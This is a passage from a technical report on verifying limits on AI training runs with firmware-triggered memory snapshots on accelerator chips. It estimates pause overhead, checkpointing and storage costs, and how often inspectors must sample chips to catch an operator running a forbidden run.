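| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | 11.6% | 1.0% | 145% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the first formula doesn't hold for the longer pause. 100,000 pauses of 1.25 seconds add up to 35 hours, so some must overlap to fit into a day. The second formula levels off at d / t because more snapshots add little to the delay once nearly every step contains a pause.

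### How often the chips wait for each other

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers five months of training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. In real training, chips wait for one another at many points in each step. Chips that share a layer's work exchange results after every layer. Chips that hold different layers pass data along a pipeline many times per step. Complete copies of the model, called replicas, train on different data and exchange their weight corrections once per step.

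Two pauses overlap fully only if they fall between the same two waiting points, so the more often chips wait for each other, the closer the loss gets to the first formula's result. If all 100,000 chips had to wait for each other every second, pauses of 1.25 seconds would add 13.7%. If they had to wait every tenth of a second, the pauses would add 14.4%.

But the most frequent waits involve only small groups of chips, so the actual loss should lie between the two formulas. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta, tested on 98,000 chips, with steps of about 20 seconds and 10 to 20 replicas. A more realistic estimate uses these figures and assumes that pauses within a replica always add up, pauses in different replicas overlap, and each step waits for the replica with the most pauses. For 100,000 chips at f =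 0.1, pauses of 1.25 seconds would then add 6.4% to 7.0% to the training time, and pauses of 0.1 seconds would add 0.5% to 0.6%.

The slowdown may be smaller because chips often have to wait for other reasons, and a short pause on a chip that would otherwise be idle does not delay the run. Lin and colleagues estimated that 42.5% of the jobs they studied ran at least 10% slower than they would have if all chips had kept pace. A common cause was extra work at the last stage of the pipeline.

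ByteDance's engineers dealt with a similar problem. The Python programs that control the chips stop now and then to free unused memory. Each stop can take hundreds of milliseconds, and because the programs stop at different times, each stop can hold up the entire job. The engineers made all the programs free their memory at the same time, every 500 steps, which improved the performance of a job with 128 replicas by 12.6%. Some of the gain may have come from freeing memory less often.

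An operator can also limit the loss by continuing without the paused replica, as Meta's system does after a failure. The replica later fetches the current weights from the others and contributes nothing to the step in which it rejoins. With 10 to 20 replicas, leaving one out of a 20-second step loses as much work as the whole cluster does in one to two seconds. This is about the same as the loss from waiting out a 1.25-second pause, so leaving the replica out would help only with much longer pauses, such as the 40 seconds that a general-purpose tool needs. Meta's system also waits 60 seconds before it treats an unresponsive chip as failed, so an operator would have to shorten that wait.

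### One trigger for many chips

If all the chips pause together, none waits for another, and the share of time lost doesn't depend on N. At f = 0.1 and d = 1.25 seconds, the run loses about 0.000145% of its time, the same share as a chip working alone.

The chips don't have to stop at exactly the same instant. Salpekar and colleagues report that, at a scale of 100,000 chips, replicas took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy in an early version of their procedure, which they reduced to 0.7 seconds. If a snapshot signal reached the last chip 0.7 seconds after the first, the loss at f = 0.1 would be only 0.00023%.

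Smaller groups could also share a trigger. The table assumes 100,000 chips, f = 0.1, pauses of 1.25 seconds and no overlap between groups.

| Chips that pause together | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 8 (one H100 server) | 1.8% |
| 72 (one NVL72 rack) | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% |
| 100,000 | 0.000145% |

Using one trigger per rack would therefore remove most of the loss, but simultaneous snapshots give the verifier fewer independent chances to catch a forbidden run.

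The main obstacle is Shavit's objection that the operator could swap the weights before passing the signal to the chip. Modern checkpointing would make that swap faster, because the operator doesn't need to save the real weights first if the host already holds a recent copy. The operator can load a harmless 10 GB shard from the host in about 0.16 seconds, or copy one from elsewhere in the chip's memory in about 6 milliseconds. A deadline for delivering the signal would have to be shorter than the time the swap takes.

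A design could instead prevent the operator from recognising the signal. It would need at least the following:

- The verifier's server sends each chip an encrypted message at regular intervals. Almost none of the messages order a snapshot, and only the chip's firmware can read them.
- An order specifies a time slightly in the future. Otherwise, the operator could deliver the messages to one chip first, see whether it paused, and then swap the weights on the others.
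- Each chip has a clock that the operator can't adjust.
- A chip that misses a message takes a snapshot anyway, at a random moment chosen by its firmware. This stops the operator from avoiding snapshots by blocking messages.

The shared trigger is only a sketch, and it has a weakness that independent triggers don't. An operator that managed to read the messages on one chip would know when every chip in the group would pause. A network fault could also set off many extra snapshots at different times, which would bring back the waiting the trigger was meant to avoid.

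### What operators achieve with checkpoints

Operators already copy weights off their chips regularly when they save checkpoints. *Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, describes two phases, in which the training software first copies the weights and optimizer state out of the chips' memory, usually to the host, and then writes the copy to storage. The simplest systems stop training for both phases, while newer ones write in the background and also overlap the copying with computation. The weights change only during the update at the end of a step, so the software can copy them while the chips process the next batch.

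The background write can still delay training if it hasn't finished when the next checkpoint is due. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed this by saving a model with 1.3 billion weights at every step on four machines. Each step normally took 1.77 seconds. Training took 9.5 times as long when it stopped for both phases, 8.45 times as long with background writing, and 3.5 times as long when the machines also divided the writing among themselves.

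CheckFreq, an early system that tried to keep this overhead low, measures how much a checkpoint slows training at the start of a run and uses the result to set how often to save. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it saved a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights about every 35 steps, and training was about 9% slower than with their own system. For three other models, it underestimated the overhead and saved too often. Storage has since become less of a bottleneck. *TierCheck* (2026) reports writing a checkpoint of a 20-billion-weight model in 3.1 to 3.2 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for CheckFreq.

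Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates how often a large run should save. Frequent checkpoints cost more time, but infrequent ones mean that more work is lost when a chip fails. If each checkpoint takes c seconds, the run saves every T seconds, and g chips each fail at a rate of λ per second, then

share of time lost = c / T + g × λ × T / 2

The loss is smallest when T is the square root of 2c / (g × λ). For the training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, Epoch AI calculates that the best schedule was a 2.5-second checkpoint every four minutes. Checkpoints and failures together would then take up about 2.1% of the time, and checkpoints would account for roughly half of that. Independent 1.25-second snapshots at f = 0.1 would take up to 2.4% of the same cluster's time.

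The time lost to independent snapshots also grows faster with the number of chips than the time lost to checkpoints. With ten times as many chips, snapshots that didn't overlap would take up ten times as much of the run. Checkpoints would take up only about 3.2 times as much under the best schedule, because all chips save together, assuming each checkpoint took the same time as before. Epoch AI estimates that checkpoints and failures would overwhelm a run of this kind only at around 70 million chips, whereas 1.25-second pauses without overlap would fill the whole day at about 690,000.

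Epoch AI also calculates that copying each chip's data to four other chips, instead of to storage, would reduce the 2.5 seconds to 0.32 seconds. Several recent systems similarly keep frequent checkpoints in memory. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system with two buffers in host memory. While one buffer receives data from the chip, the software prepares the other's contents and sends them to other machines as a backup. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that copies each chip's state to its host during the step and sends the optimizer state to a neighbouring machine. Training waits only if the transfer hasn't finished when the next update is due.

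*LayerCheck* (2026) reduces the data written to storage by saving slowly changing layers less often. The table shows how much these three systems slowed training when they saved at every step.

| System | Where the copy goes | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* | Host memory and other machines | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, 32 to 256 A100s | Host memory and a neighbouring machine | −0.4% to 1.1% |
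| *LayerCheck* | Storage | 11.7% to 20.0% |

ByteDance's result is the strongest evidence for large clusters, because its tests used up to 16,384 chips. In the largest test, an ordinary checkpoint stopped training for 13 seconds and reduced efficiency to 43%, which implies steps of about 9.7 seconds. At that pace, each chip could save its state about 8,900 times a day. The new system stopped training for 0.02 seconds per step, or 0.2% of the time, but the total efficiency loss was 0.9%. The rest probably came from copying that competed with training for bandwidth. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also distinguishes direct stalls from the indirect slowdown caused by background copying.

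Xie and colleagues claim that their system has no overhead, but this is harder to assess. In one test with a 21-billion-weight model, steps with checkpointing were almost 5% faster than steps without it. The researchers attribute such differences to noise, but noise of that size could also hide a real slowdown of 1% or 2%.

### Checkpoints rebuilt from network traffic

Checkmate, a system built by Bhardwaj and colleagues, backs up the weights without copying them off the chips. The new weights can be computed from the old weights and the corrections, which the replicas already send each other at every step. The training machines mark one complete set of corrections, and the network switches copy the marked packets to a separate group of ordinary CPU servers. These servers start with the same weights as the chips and apply each update themselves, so their copy is always current.

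In tests with 12 A100s, Checkmate saved at every step and trained as fast as a system that took no checkpoints. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16,000 chips would need 128 extra servers and 256 extra network connections, together costing about $1.7 million. They haven't tested Checkmate at that scale. The design would also need changes for common training methods that divide the weights or optimizer state among replicas.

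### What still works when the verifier can't trust the software

These checkpointing systems depend on the operator's software, which a verifier can't trust to make an honest record. But the software can still copy the weights out in the background if the firmware hashes them before the chip resumes. Hashing a 10 GB shard takes up to 26 milliseconds.

The copy may take longer than the 0.16 seconds that the H100's rated link speed implies. Salpekar and colleagues found that moving optimizer data in the other direction, from the host to the chip, took about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that rate, the copy would take 0.6 seconds, still short compared with a 20-second step. The operator has good reason to finish the copy before the next update, because it couldn't explain the hash without the data.

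If the whole pause took 26 milliseconds, 100,000 chips pausing independently at f = 0.1 would lose at most 0.3% of their time, compared with 14.5% for 1.25-second pauses. A pause that short is possible only if the running program stops almost instantly and the firmware knows where the weights are. Copying the whole memory has to finish before training resumes, because much of the memory holds working data that changes constantly. Difficulty in finding the weights could therefore slow a large cluster far more than the hashing does.

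The firmware has to interrupt the training software without warning, even if this sometimes happens partway through an update. If the software chose when to take the snapshot, the operator could swap the weights first.

*GoCkpt* (2025) copies different parts of the model during different steps, which reduces interruptions by 86.7% compared with earlier systems. The host then uses the weight corrections to bring all parts to the same version. A verifier would have to trust the host's calculation to accept a hash of the result.

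Checkmate has a similar problem, because the operator's machines decide which packets to mark. They could mark corrections from a harmless run and leave the forbidden run unrecorded. Checkmate could still be useful alongside hashes taken on the chip, because the CPU servers could supply the weights behind each hash and the chip would not have to send out a copy. But the servers' weights would have to match the chip's to the last bit. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no differences to eight decimal places, which is enough to resume training but doesn't guarantee the same hash.

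## How much data must be moved and stored

At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a cluster of 100,000 H100s takes 10,000 snapshots a day. The hashes, at 32 bytes each, total 320 kB a day, or 117 MB a year, and the verifier could keep them indefinitely. Full copies of each chip's 80 GB of memory total 800 TB a day. If the operator keeps each copy for 30 days, it needs 24 petabytes (PB) of storage.

### What the disks cost

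Storing 24 PB takes 857 disks and costs about 430,000 euros at the early 2026 price of 500 euros per 28 TB disk, which Cankaya and colleagues used for network traffic. This again excludes servers, spare disks and electricity.

Disks now cost about two to three times as much. A 24 TB Toshiba data-centre disk rose from 386 to 602 euros in the four months to January 2026, according to Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months*. Hardware-Mag lists the same model at 830 euros. An older 18 TB Toshiba disk reached 858 euros in September, three times its price a year earlier, according to 24tv.ua's *Цены на накопители будут расти еще год*. For 24 PB, the operator would pay 830,000 euros for the 24 TB disks at Hardware-Mag's price, or 1.14 million euros for the 18 TB disks at the September price.

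Consumer prices have risen less. Hard disks in Germany cost 41% more in October than a year earlier, according to official figures reported in Frischholz's *Festplatten 41 Prozent teurer*. But an operator may not be able to buy consumer disks in bulk. A 28 TB external drive from Seagate retailed for $570 in mid-2026, close to the figure that Cankaya and colleagues used. TechRadar's *Where are all 28TB external hard drives* reports that it was sold out at seven retailers and that resellers were charging about $1,000. Seagate has already allocated almost all its production through 2027, according to SlashGear's *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down?*, and about 90% of its capacity goes to data centres.

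Flash drives are faster, but a 30 TB data-centre drive costs $22,600, or 18.6 times as much as hard disk storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Storing the snapshots on flash would cost about $18 million.

The table shows how the volume grows with the snapshot rate, using the price of 830 euros per 24 TB.

| Snapshots per chip per day | Copied per day | Average flow | Kept for 30 days | Disks |
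|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 TB | 9.3 GB/s | 24 PB | €0.83 million |
| 1 | 8 PB | 93 GB/s | 240 PB | €8.3 million |
| 24 | 192 PB | 2.2 TB/s | 5,760 PB | €199 million |

At $30,000 per chip, the cluster's accelerators cost $3 billion, so the disks in the first row add less than 0.1%. Complete storage systems cost more than bare disks, and their prices are rising too. NetApp, which makes such systems, raised its prices for disk-based models by 10% at the end of October, and by a further 5% to 30% for those using 24 TB disks, according to ServerNews' *Пора экономить*. Electricity adds little, since 1,000 disks at an assumed 10 watts each draw about as much power as 14 H100s.

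### Moving the copies off the chips

An average flow of 9.3 GB/s is tiny for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The chips' network connections can together send 5,000 TB/s, and NVIDIA's recommendations for shared storage, scaled to this many chips, range from 2.7 to 24 TB/s. At that rate, snapshots would use 0.34% of the lowest recommended write speed. At 24 snapshots per chip per day, they would use about 80%, leaving little capacity for ordinary checkpoints.

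Independent snapshots also arrive at a fairly even pace, about one every 8.6 seconds across the cluster. If 256 chips share storage that can write 7 GB/s, writing one 80 GB copy takes 11 seconds. On average, between one and two copies would then be on their way to storage at any time, usually from different parts of the cluster.

The operator may not need shared storage, because the server's own disks could hold the snapshots. Each chip's share of the data disks in a DGX H100 server is 3.84 TB, enough for 48 full copies. The average of three snapshots per chip in 30 days would fill 6% of that space. If that much space is free, the operator could avoid buying new disks, but a fault that destroyed the server's disks would also destroy the evidence.

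If a shared trigger pauses all the chips at once, the average data rate stays the same, but the data arrives in bursts of 8 PB, one every ten days on average. The table shows how long a burst takes at each stage.

| Where the 8 PB goes | Time at full speed |
|---|---|
| From the chips to host memory | 1.25 s |
| Across the cluster network | 1.6 s |
| To the servers' own disks | 13 s |
| To shared storage, highest recommendation | 5.5 minutes |
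| To shared storage, lowest recommendation | 49 minutes |

Training can resume after the first stage. Each chip has about 250 GB of host memory, which is enough to hold the copy while it waits for storage. The operator could spread the writing over a whole day, which would reduce the write rate to 93 GB/s. But the copy would meanwhile occupy 80 GB of host memory per chip, and checkpointing systems that keep their buffers there might need the space.

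### Checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model

A replayable record also requires checkpoints. In many large runs, these contain the weights (also called parameters) and two running averages for each weight. The table shows a common layout.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Total for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit numbers, for the main calculations | 2 | 2 TB |
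| The same weights in 32-bit numbers | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the corrections | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the squared corrections | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The 32-bit copy is necessary because many corrections are so small that rounding would erase them if the software added them to 16-bit weights. The software doesn't save the corrections, because it calculates new ones at the next step. Other layouts use fewer bytes, for example by storing the averages in shorter numbers.

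A checkpoint takes up 14 TB, and the cluster's memory can hold 8 PB. A snapshot of every chip's memory takes up as much space as 571 checkpoints because it also includes repeated copies of the model and large amounts of working data.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Meta saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes in earlier work. The table compares that interval with others over a 90-day run, using the same disk price as before.

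| Interval | Checkpoints | Volume | Average flow | Disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 1.3 PB | 0.16 GB/s | €44,000 |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 30 PB | 3.9 GB/s | €1.0 million |
| 30 minutes | 4,320 | 60 PB | 7.8 GB/s | €2.1 million |
| 10 seconds (every step) | 777,600 | 10,900 PB | 1.4 TB/s | €376 million |

An operator needs only the latest good checkpoint to recover from a fault and can overwrite the older ones. But a verifier may ask about any part of the run, so the operator has to keep every checkpoint. The additional expense of hourly checkpoints therefore comes mainly from keeping files the operator would otherwise delete.

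Meta reports that the storage it built for training Llama 3 held 240 PB and could sustain 2 TB/s. The hourly checkpoints would fill about an eighth of it, and the 30 days of snapshots a tenth. Checkpoints at every step would run out of capacity before bandwidth, since they would use 70% of the sustained speed but fill the system in two days. Storing them for the whole run would take 45 such systems, or more than 450,000 disks of 24 TB, and disk manufacturers have already sold most of their output.

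### Reducing the volume

**Weights only.** If each chip's weight shard is 10 GB, as assumed earlier, saving only the shard reduces 30 days of snapshots from 24 PB to 3 PB. Saving only the 16-bit weights would shrink a checkpoint from 14 bytes per parameter to 2. But replay also needs the running averages, so the operator could save a full checkpoint every hour and only the 16-bit weights in between. The verifier would start each replay from a full checkpoint and use the smaller ones to check the result along the way. A full checkpoint could also omit the 16-bit weights if the software can recreate them exactly by rounding the 32-bit copy, which would reduce it to 12 bytes per parameter.

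Saving 1,000 random blocks from each snapshot would reduce the volume much further, to 2.4 TB in 30 days, which fits on one disk.

All replicas of the model have the same weights after each update, so the estimates above assume that the operator saves only one copy. With 20 replicas, saving every copy would take 280 TB per checkpoint instead of 14 TB.

Independent snapshots offer almost no such saving. The cluster takes only about 1.2 snapshots per 10-second step, and two of them would match only if they came from the same step and the same part of the model. A shared trigger would produce many matching shards, and the operator could keep one copy of each. The saving is greatest in inference, because the weights don't change. If the whole cluster served one model with a trillion 16-bit weights, a single 2 TB copy could supply the weights for every snapshot. The rest of the memory, including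 customers' requests, would differ from chip to chip.

Removing duplicate blocks doesn't interfere with the hash as long as the operator can reconstruct the original bytes exactly. To do that, it must also record which blocks belong to each snapshot and in what order.

**Differences.** Checkmate's CPU servers apply each step's corrections and keep only the current model, but an operator could also store the corrections. At an assumed two bytes per parameter, each step would add 2 TB instead of 14 TB. With hourly checkpoints, the 90-day run would need about 1,590 PB of storage instead of 10,900 PB, and the disks would cost about 55 million euros. To recover a particular step, the operator would apply at most 359 corrections to the last checkpoint before it, without repeating the much larger calculations that produced them. The arithmetic would have to match the original run bit for bit.

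Storing only the weights that changed is less useful in full training, because nearly all the 32-bit weights change at every step. It is more promising for the 16-bit copies, which have only two or three significant digits, so a small correction often leaves them unchanged.

Weights compress less well than text because their final digits look almost random. Their magnitudes are more predictable, and a common 16-bit format uses eight bits to store each number's approximate magnitude. If compression reduced those eight bits to an average of three (an assumed figure), the weights would shrink by 31%. The percentage saved on 32-bit numbers would be about half as large. Empty regions of memory compress to almost nothing, so a full copy of a chip's memory could shrink considerably if much of it is unused.

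Compression must be lossless, or the hash would no longer match. It must also come before encryption, because encrypted data look random and don't compress.

The storage needed equals the daily volume times the number of days the operator keeps it. A year of full copies would take up 292 PB. The operator can store less if the verifier announces which chips it will check, because the operator can then delete the other chips' snapshots. If the verifier picked 1% of the chips at the end of each day, the operator would need room for that day's 800 TB plus 8 TB for each of the past 30 days, or about 1 PB.

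The verifier must choose snapshots only after it holds the hashes. Otherwise, the operator would know which chips to tamper with before the inspection. If the operator deletes the other snapshots early, a verifier that finds something suspicious can't go back to them. The verifier may therefore want the operator to keep a larger sample until the first checks are complete.

### What a retention rule must specify

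If the operator has deleted the data behind a hash, the verifier can tell from the hash only that the chip took a snapshot, not whether the run was permitted. An operator could save all the required data, then destroy the incriminating disks and claim they failed. Honest operators' disks also fail, so the verifier needs a way to distinguish accidental loss from deliberate destruction.

If 1.5% of disks fail each year and an honest operator keeps one copy of each snapshot, it would lose about 375 of its 300,000 snapshots over 30 days. With two copies on separate disks that fail independently, it would lose fewer than one a month, even if it never replaced a failed disk. The second copy doubles spending on disks. Many storage systems instead add recovery data. For example, adding two disks to every eight costs 25% more than storing one copy, and no data is lost if any two of the ten fail. With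 either kind of protection, the verifier could treat repeated losses as evidence of cheating.

An operator can recompute a snapshot instead of storing it, but then has to keep what the recomputation requires. For inference, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator log the versions of its low-level programs, which requests it processed together, the random seeds and how the software divided the work among chips. To recompute snapshots, the operator might also have to keep some of its old accelerators or use software that reproduces their rounding exactly. Deleting the only copy of a snapshot would be risky until the operator has successfully recomputed it.

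A retention rule for snapshots and checkpoints would therefore have to settle at least the following:

- **Contents.** The operator needs to know whether to keep the whole memory or only the weights, and which settings, programs and training data to keep with them. If it encrypts the files, it must keep the keys as well.
- **Format.** The operator must be able to restore the bytes in the order in which the chip hashed them, with the same block size if the chip used a hash tree.
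- **Duration.** Snapshots can expire a fixed time after the chip takes them. Checkpoints should expire only after the run ends and the verifier has had time to inspect it, because the history has to reach back to the random starting weights. With 30 days for inspection, the first checkpoint of a 90-day run would stay on disk for 120 days.
- **Losses.** The rule should set the number of copies, the share of records that the operator may lose, and the consequences of losing more.
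- **Deletion.** The verifier should confirm in writing when the operator may delete a record, and an open investigation should suspend all deletion.

The rule also has to protect the operator. Months of snapshots would contain many copies of valuable weights, and anyone who stole the disks might be able to reconstruct the model. Encryption reduces this risk if the operator stores the keys elsewhere.

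### The memory on the chip

Shavit suggests that operators could remove the disks and other sensitive storage from selected servers, then send the servers to a neutral site for inspection. If the chips keep their own hashes, the protected memory must be part of the accelerator so that the hashes travel with the chip while the full copies stay with the operator.

A useful record should also include more than the 32-byte hash, such as the time, a serial number, the memory addresses and a hash of the running program, which might bring it to 128 bytes (an assumed size). A chip takes about 37 snapshots a year at f = 0.1, but some chips take many more because the timing is random. Room for 100 records per year would be enough for practically every chip and would take 12.8 kB. At one snapshot an hour, the records would take about 1.1 MB a year.

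The firmware must not overwrite old records when the memory is full, because an operator that found a way to trigger extra snapshots could then erase an incriminating one. The firmware could instead stop the chip until an inspector has read the memory, but this would be very expensive for an honest operator whose memory filled up.

With a hash chain, the chip needs to store only a 32-byte hash and a count of the snapshots so far. After each snapshot, the chip hashes the new record together with the previous hash and replaces the old hash with the new one. The operator keeps the full list of records on an ordinary disk. At inspection, the verifier recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares the final hash with the one on the chip. If the operator has changed or removed any record, the hashes will differ.

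The chip then needs the same small amount of protected memory at any snapshot rate. The count must only go up, or the operator could restore an earlier result and drop the latest records. The firmware should keep the old result until it has finished writing the new one, in case the power fails during the write. If one record in the chain is lost, the verifier can't check the rest, so the operator should keep several copies of the list. At 128 bytes per record, the list for the whole cluster grows by only 1.3 MB a day.

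## How often chips must be sampled to catch a cheater

Pauses, data traffic and disk space all grow with the snapshot rate, so an operator would prefer the lowest rate that still lets a verifier detect a forbidden run. That rate depends mainly on how the verifier reads the records. Shavit assumes that inspectors physically examine a random sample of chips, and calculates how many chips they must examine.

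### How many chips to inspect

An inspector first checks a chip's serial number to confirm that it is the right chip and that the operator hasn't sold it, then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspector can find a hash from the forbidden run only if the sampled chip was used in the run and took a snapshot during it.

Shavit's formula uses these quantities, besides the snapshot rate f:

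- H is the size of run that the verifier wants to catch, measured in calculations.
- a is the number of calculations that one chip can do in a day, so H / a is the size of the run in chip-days.
- T is the number of days that the run lasts.
- C is the number of chips that the operator owns.
- T_m is the number of days in each inspection period.
- p is the probability with which the verifier wants to catch the run.
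- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period.

The derivation has five steps:

1. A run of H / a chip-days that lasts T days needs H / (a × T) chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is therefore q = H / (a × T × C).
2. Snapshots follow a Poisson distribution, so a chip goes through a whole period without one with probability exp(−f × T_m). The chance that it holds at least one is w = 1 − exp(−f × T_m).
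3. One inspection finds evidence with probability q × w, and s inspections all fail with probability (1 − q × w)^s.
4. The verifier wants this probability to be at most 1 − p.
5. A run that lasts several periods gives the verifier several rounds of inspections, so each round can be smaller by a factor of T_m / T.

The result is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × w) × T_m / T

For example, suppose an operator with 100,000 chips carries out a run of 1.47 million chip-days in 30 days, and the verifier inspects once in that time. The run uses 49,000 chips, so q is 0.49. At f = 0.1, w is 0.95, and each inspection has a 47% chance of finding evidence. Four inspections together have a 92% chance.

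Shavit aims for a 90% chance of catching a cheater. A lower chance might be enough to deter some operators. Jin and colleagues use similar reasoning for spot checks on training records, arguing that a single discovery would permanently destroy trust in the cheater.

### Inspections per year

The table gives some of Shavit's results for f = 0.1, 30-day periods and a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM are language models from 2020 to 2022. The last two rows are projections for models with 280 billion and 1 trillion weights, trained by Chinchilla's method.

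| Run to catch | H100 chip-days | Inspections, 1,000 chips | Inspections, 100,000 chips | Inspections, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 6,670 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 29,600 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 115,000 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.47 million | – | 60 | 6,020 |

For a given run, the verifier has to inspect roughly the same share of the operator's chips each year, no matter how many chips the operator owns. That share is about 24% for a run the size of GPT-3 and 0.06% for the largest run in the table.

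These figures match a simpler version of the formula, in which q × w replaces −ln(1 − q × w). The two versions give almost the same result when q × w is small, but they differ when the run uses a large part of the operator's chips. With 1,000 chips, the full formula gives about 229 inspections a year instead of 243 for GPT-3, and about 10 instead of 29 for PaLM. The simpler version gives 7 for Chinchilla-280B, but the full formula gives no value because 1,000 chips can't finish that run in 30 days.

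Shavit also estimates the staff needed for worldwide inspections. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run the size of Chinchilla-280B would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

### What the formula assumes

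The formula counts only snapshots that chips take after a run passes the threshold H, because before then the operator could still have stopped within the rules. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, in which the second half leaves H / a chip-days of incriminating work. A run only slightly over the threshold would probably leave no incriminating snapshot on the inspected chips. The verifier can correct for this by setting H at half the legal limit. If a rule forbids a run from its first step, every snapshot counts. The examples below count only chip-days in which a snapshot would be incriminating.

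Shavit also assumes that the operator divides the work perfectly among its chips and uses their full speed. This assumption is cautious because real training is slower. At an assumed 40% of rated speed, the run would take 2.5 times as many chip-days and leave 2.5 times as many snapshots, so the verifier would need fewer inspections.

Faster chips have the opposite effect. Doubling a chip's speed halves the chip-days needed for the same run, which roughly doubles the number of inspections required. More efficient training methods also reduce the size of the run needed to reach a given capability. Shavit accepts that inspections would have to increase over time to catch a model with the same capability, but expects the largest runs of each period to remain easy to detect.

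For the formula to hold, the verifier must also know which chips the operator owns, and one snapshot must be enough to expose the run. The second condition depends on the tests of training transcripts, which are still the weaker part of the scheme.

### How much a higher rate helps

The snapshot rate affects only w, the chance that a chip from the run holds a snapshot. The table shows the full formula's results for the run of 1.47 million chip-days by an operator with 100,000 chips.

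| Snapshots per chip per day (f) | Chance of a snapshot in 30 days (w) | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 1,920 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 206 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 45 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 42 |

Raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 would reduce inspections by three a year, but the chips would pause ten times as often. Lowering it to 0.01 would add about 160 inspections a year.

More inspections may still take up less computing capacity than more snapshots. If every 1.25-second pause stops a synchronous cluster of 100,000 chips, lowering f from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the lost time from 14.5% to about 0.14%. If each inspection takes an eight-chip server out of use for a day (an assumed figure), 1,920 inspections would use about 15,400 chip-days a year, or 0.04% of the cluster's capacity. This estimate leaves out the inspectors' pay and the disruption to the operator, and inspections compare less favourably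 for smaller runs, which require many more of them.

An inspector who opens a server can read all its chips. If all eight chips took part in the run and their snapshots were independent, the chance that at least one holds a snapshot after 30 days is 91% at f = 0.01, compared with 26% for a single chip. At that rate, the verifier would need to inspect about 48 servers a year, compared with 45 single chips at f = 0.1. Reading whole servers would therefore allow a snapshot rate almost ten times lower with about the same number of visits.

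### When the verifier can read every log

If every chip sends its hashes to the verifier and the verifier can trust them, no evidence goes unread. The chance of exposing the run then depends on the total number of snapshots it leaves:

chance of at least one snapshot = 1 − exp(−f × chip-days)

A run of 1.47 million chip-days has a 99.9% chance of leaving at least one snapshot if f is about 0.000005. At that rate, each chip would take a snapshot about once every 580 years on average, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would take one about every two days. The verifier would need a rate of about 0.000015 to be equally sure of getting at least ten snapshots, in case some are hard to interpret. A run the size of GPT-3 would require a rate of 0.0019, about one-fiftieth of Shavit's.

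The high rate in Shavit's design therefore comes mainly from physical inspection. Inspectors see only a few chips, so nearly every chip in the run must hold evidence. A remote reader needs only one snapshot from the whole run. It also has fewer snapshots to investigate, since 100,000 chips produce about 180 a year at a rate of 0.000005 per chip per day, compared with 3.65 million at 0.1.

Shavit thinks trustworthy remote reports may be enough to deter most operators. He adds physical inspections to catch operators who defeat the chips' protections and forge the reports. Signs of tampering on a chip are evidence in themselves, even if the chip has never taken a snapshot.

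The two methods could work together. Suppose a chip can't resume work until the verifier's server confirms that it has received the chip's hash. An operator that wanted to suppress every hash from a run on 49,000 chips would have to tamper with all of them in advance, because it couldn't know which would take snapshots. If inspectors always recognised tampering, checking four chips chosen at random from 100,000 would have a 93% chance of exposing it, however often the chips took snapshots.

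The snapshot rate matters more when the hashes stay on the chip until someone collects them. At 0.000005 snapshots a day, the whole run would leave only about seven hashes. The operator could look for the chips that hold them and tamper only with those, and 100 random inspections would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the altered chips. At 0.1 snapshots a day, about 46,600 chips would hold evidence, too many to alter without a serious risk that inspectors would find an altered chip.

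A higher rate also makes missing logs easier to notice. At f = 0.1, 100,000 chips should take 300,000 snapshots in 30 days, with random variation of about 550. If 1% of the chips stopped logging, the total would fall by 3,000, well beyond that variation. At f = 0.000005, the expected total is 15, with random variation of about four, so the total could look normal even if half the chips had stopped logging. Baker and colleagues propose a related check for records of entire workloads. Each record includes the amount of computing it covers, and the total must account for all the operator's chips.

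### Spreading the run over more time or more chips

Using fewer chips for longer would barely lower an operator's chance of being caught. If a run uses a tenth as many chips, each inspection is a tenth as likely to pick one of its chips, but the run takes ten times as long and so goes through ten times as many inspections. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, provided that the original run used no more than a fifth of the operator's chips. For a run that used exactly a fifth, the chance would fall from 90% to about 87%. Stretching a 30-day run to 100 times its length would also make it last more than eight years.

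The reduction is larger if the original run used more of the chips. If it used 49% of them, the chance of detection could fall from 90% to about 81%. The simpler formula behind Shavit's table avoids this problem because it gives the number of inspections needed in the limiting case where the operator spreads the run very thinly over time. The extra inspections in his figures, such as 243 instead of 229, are just enough to keep the chance at 90% or above.

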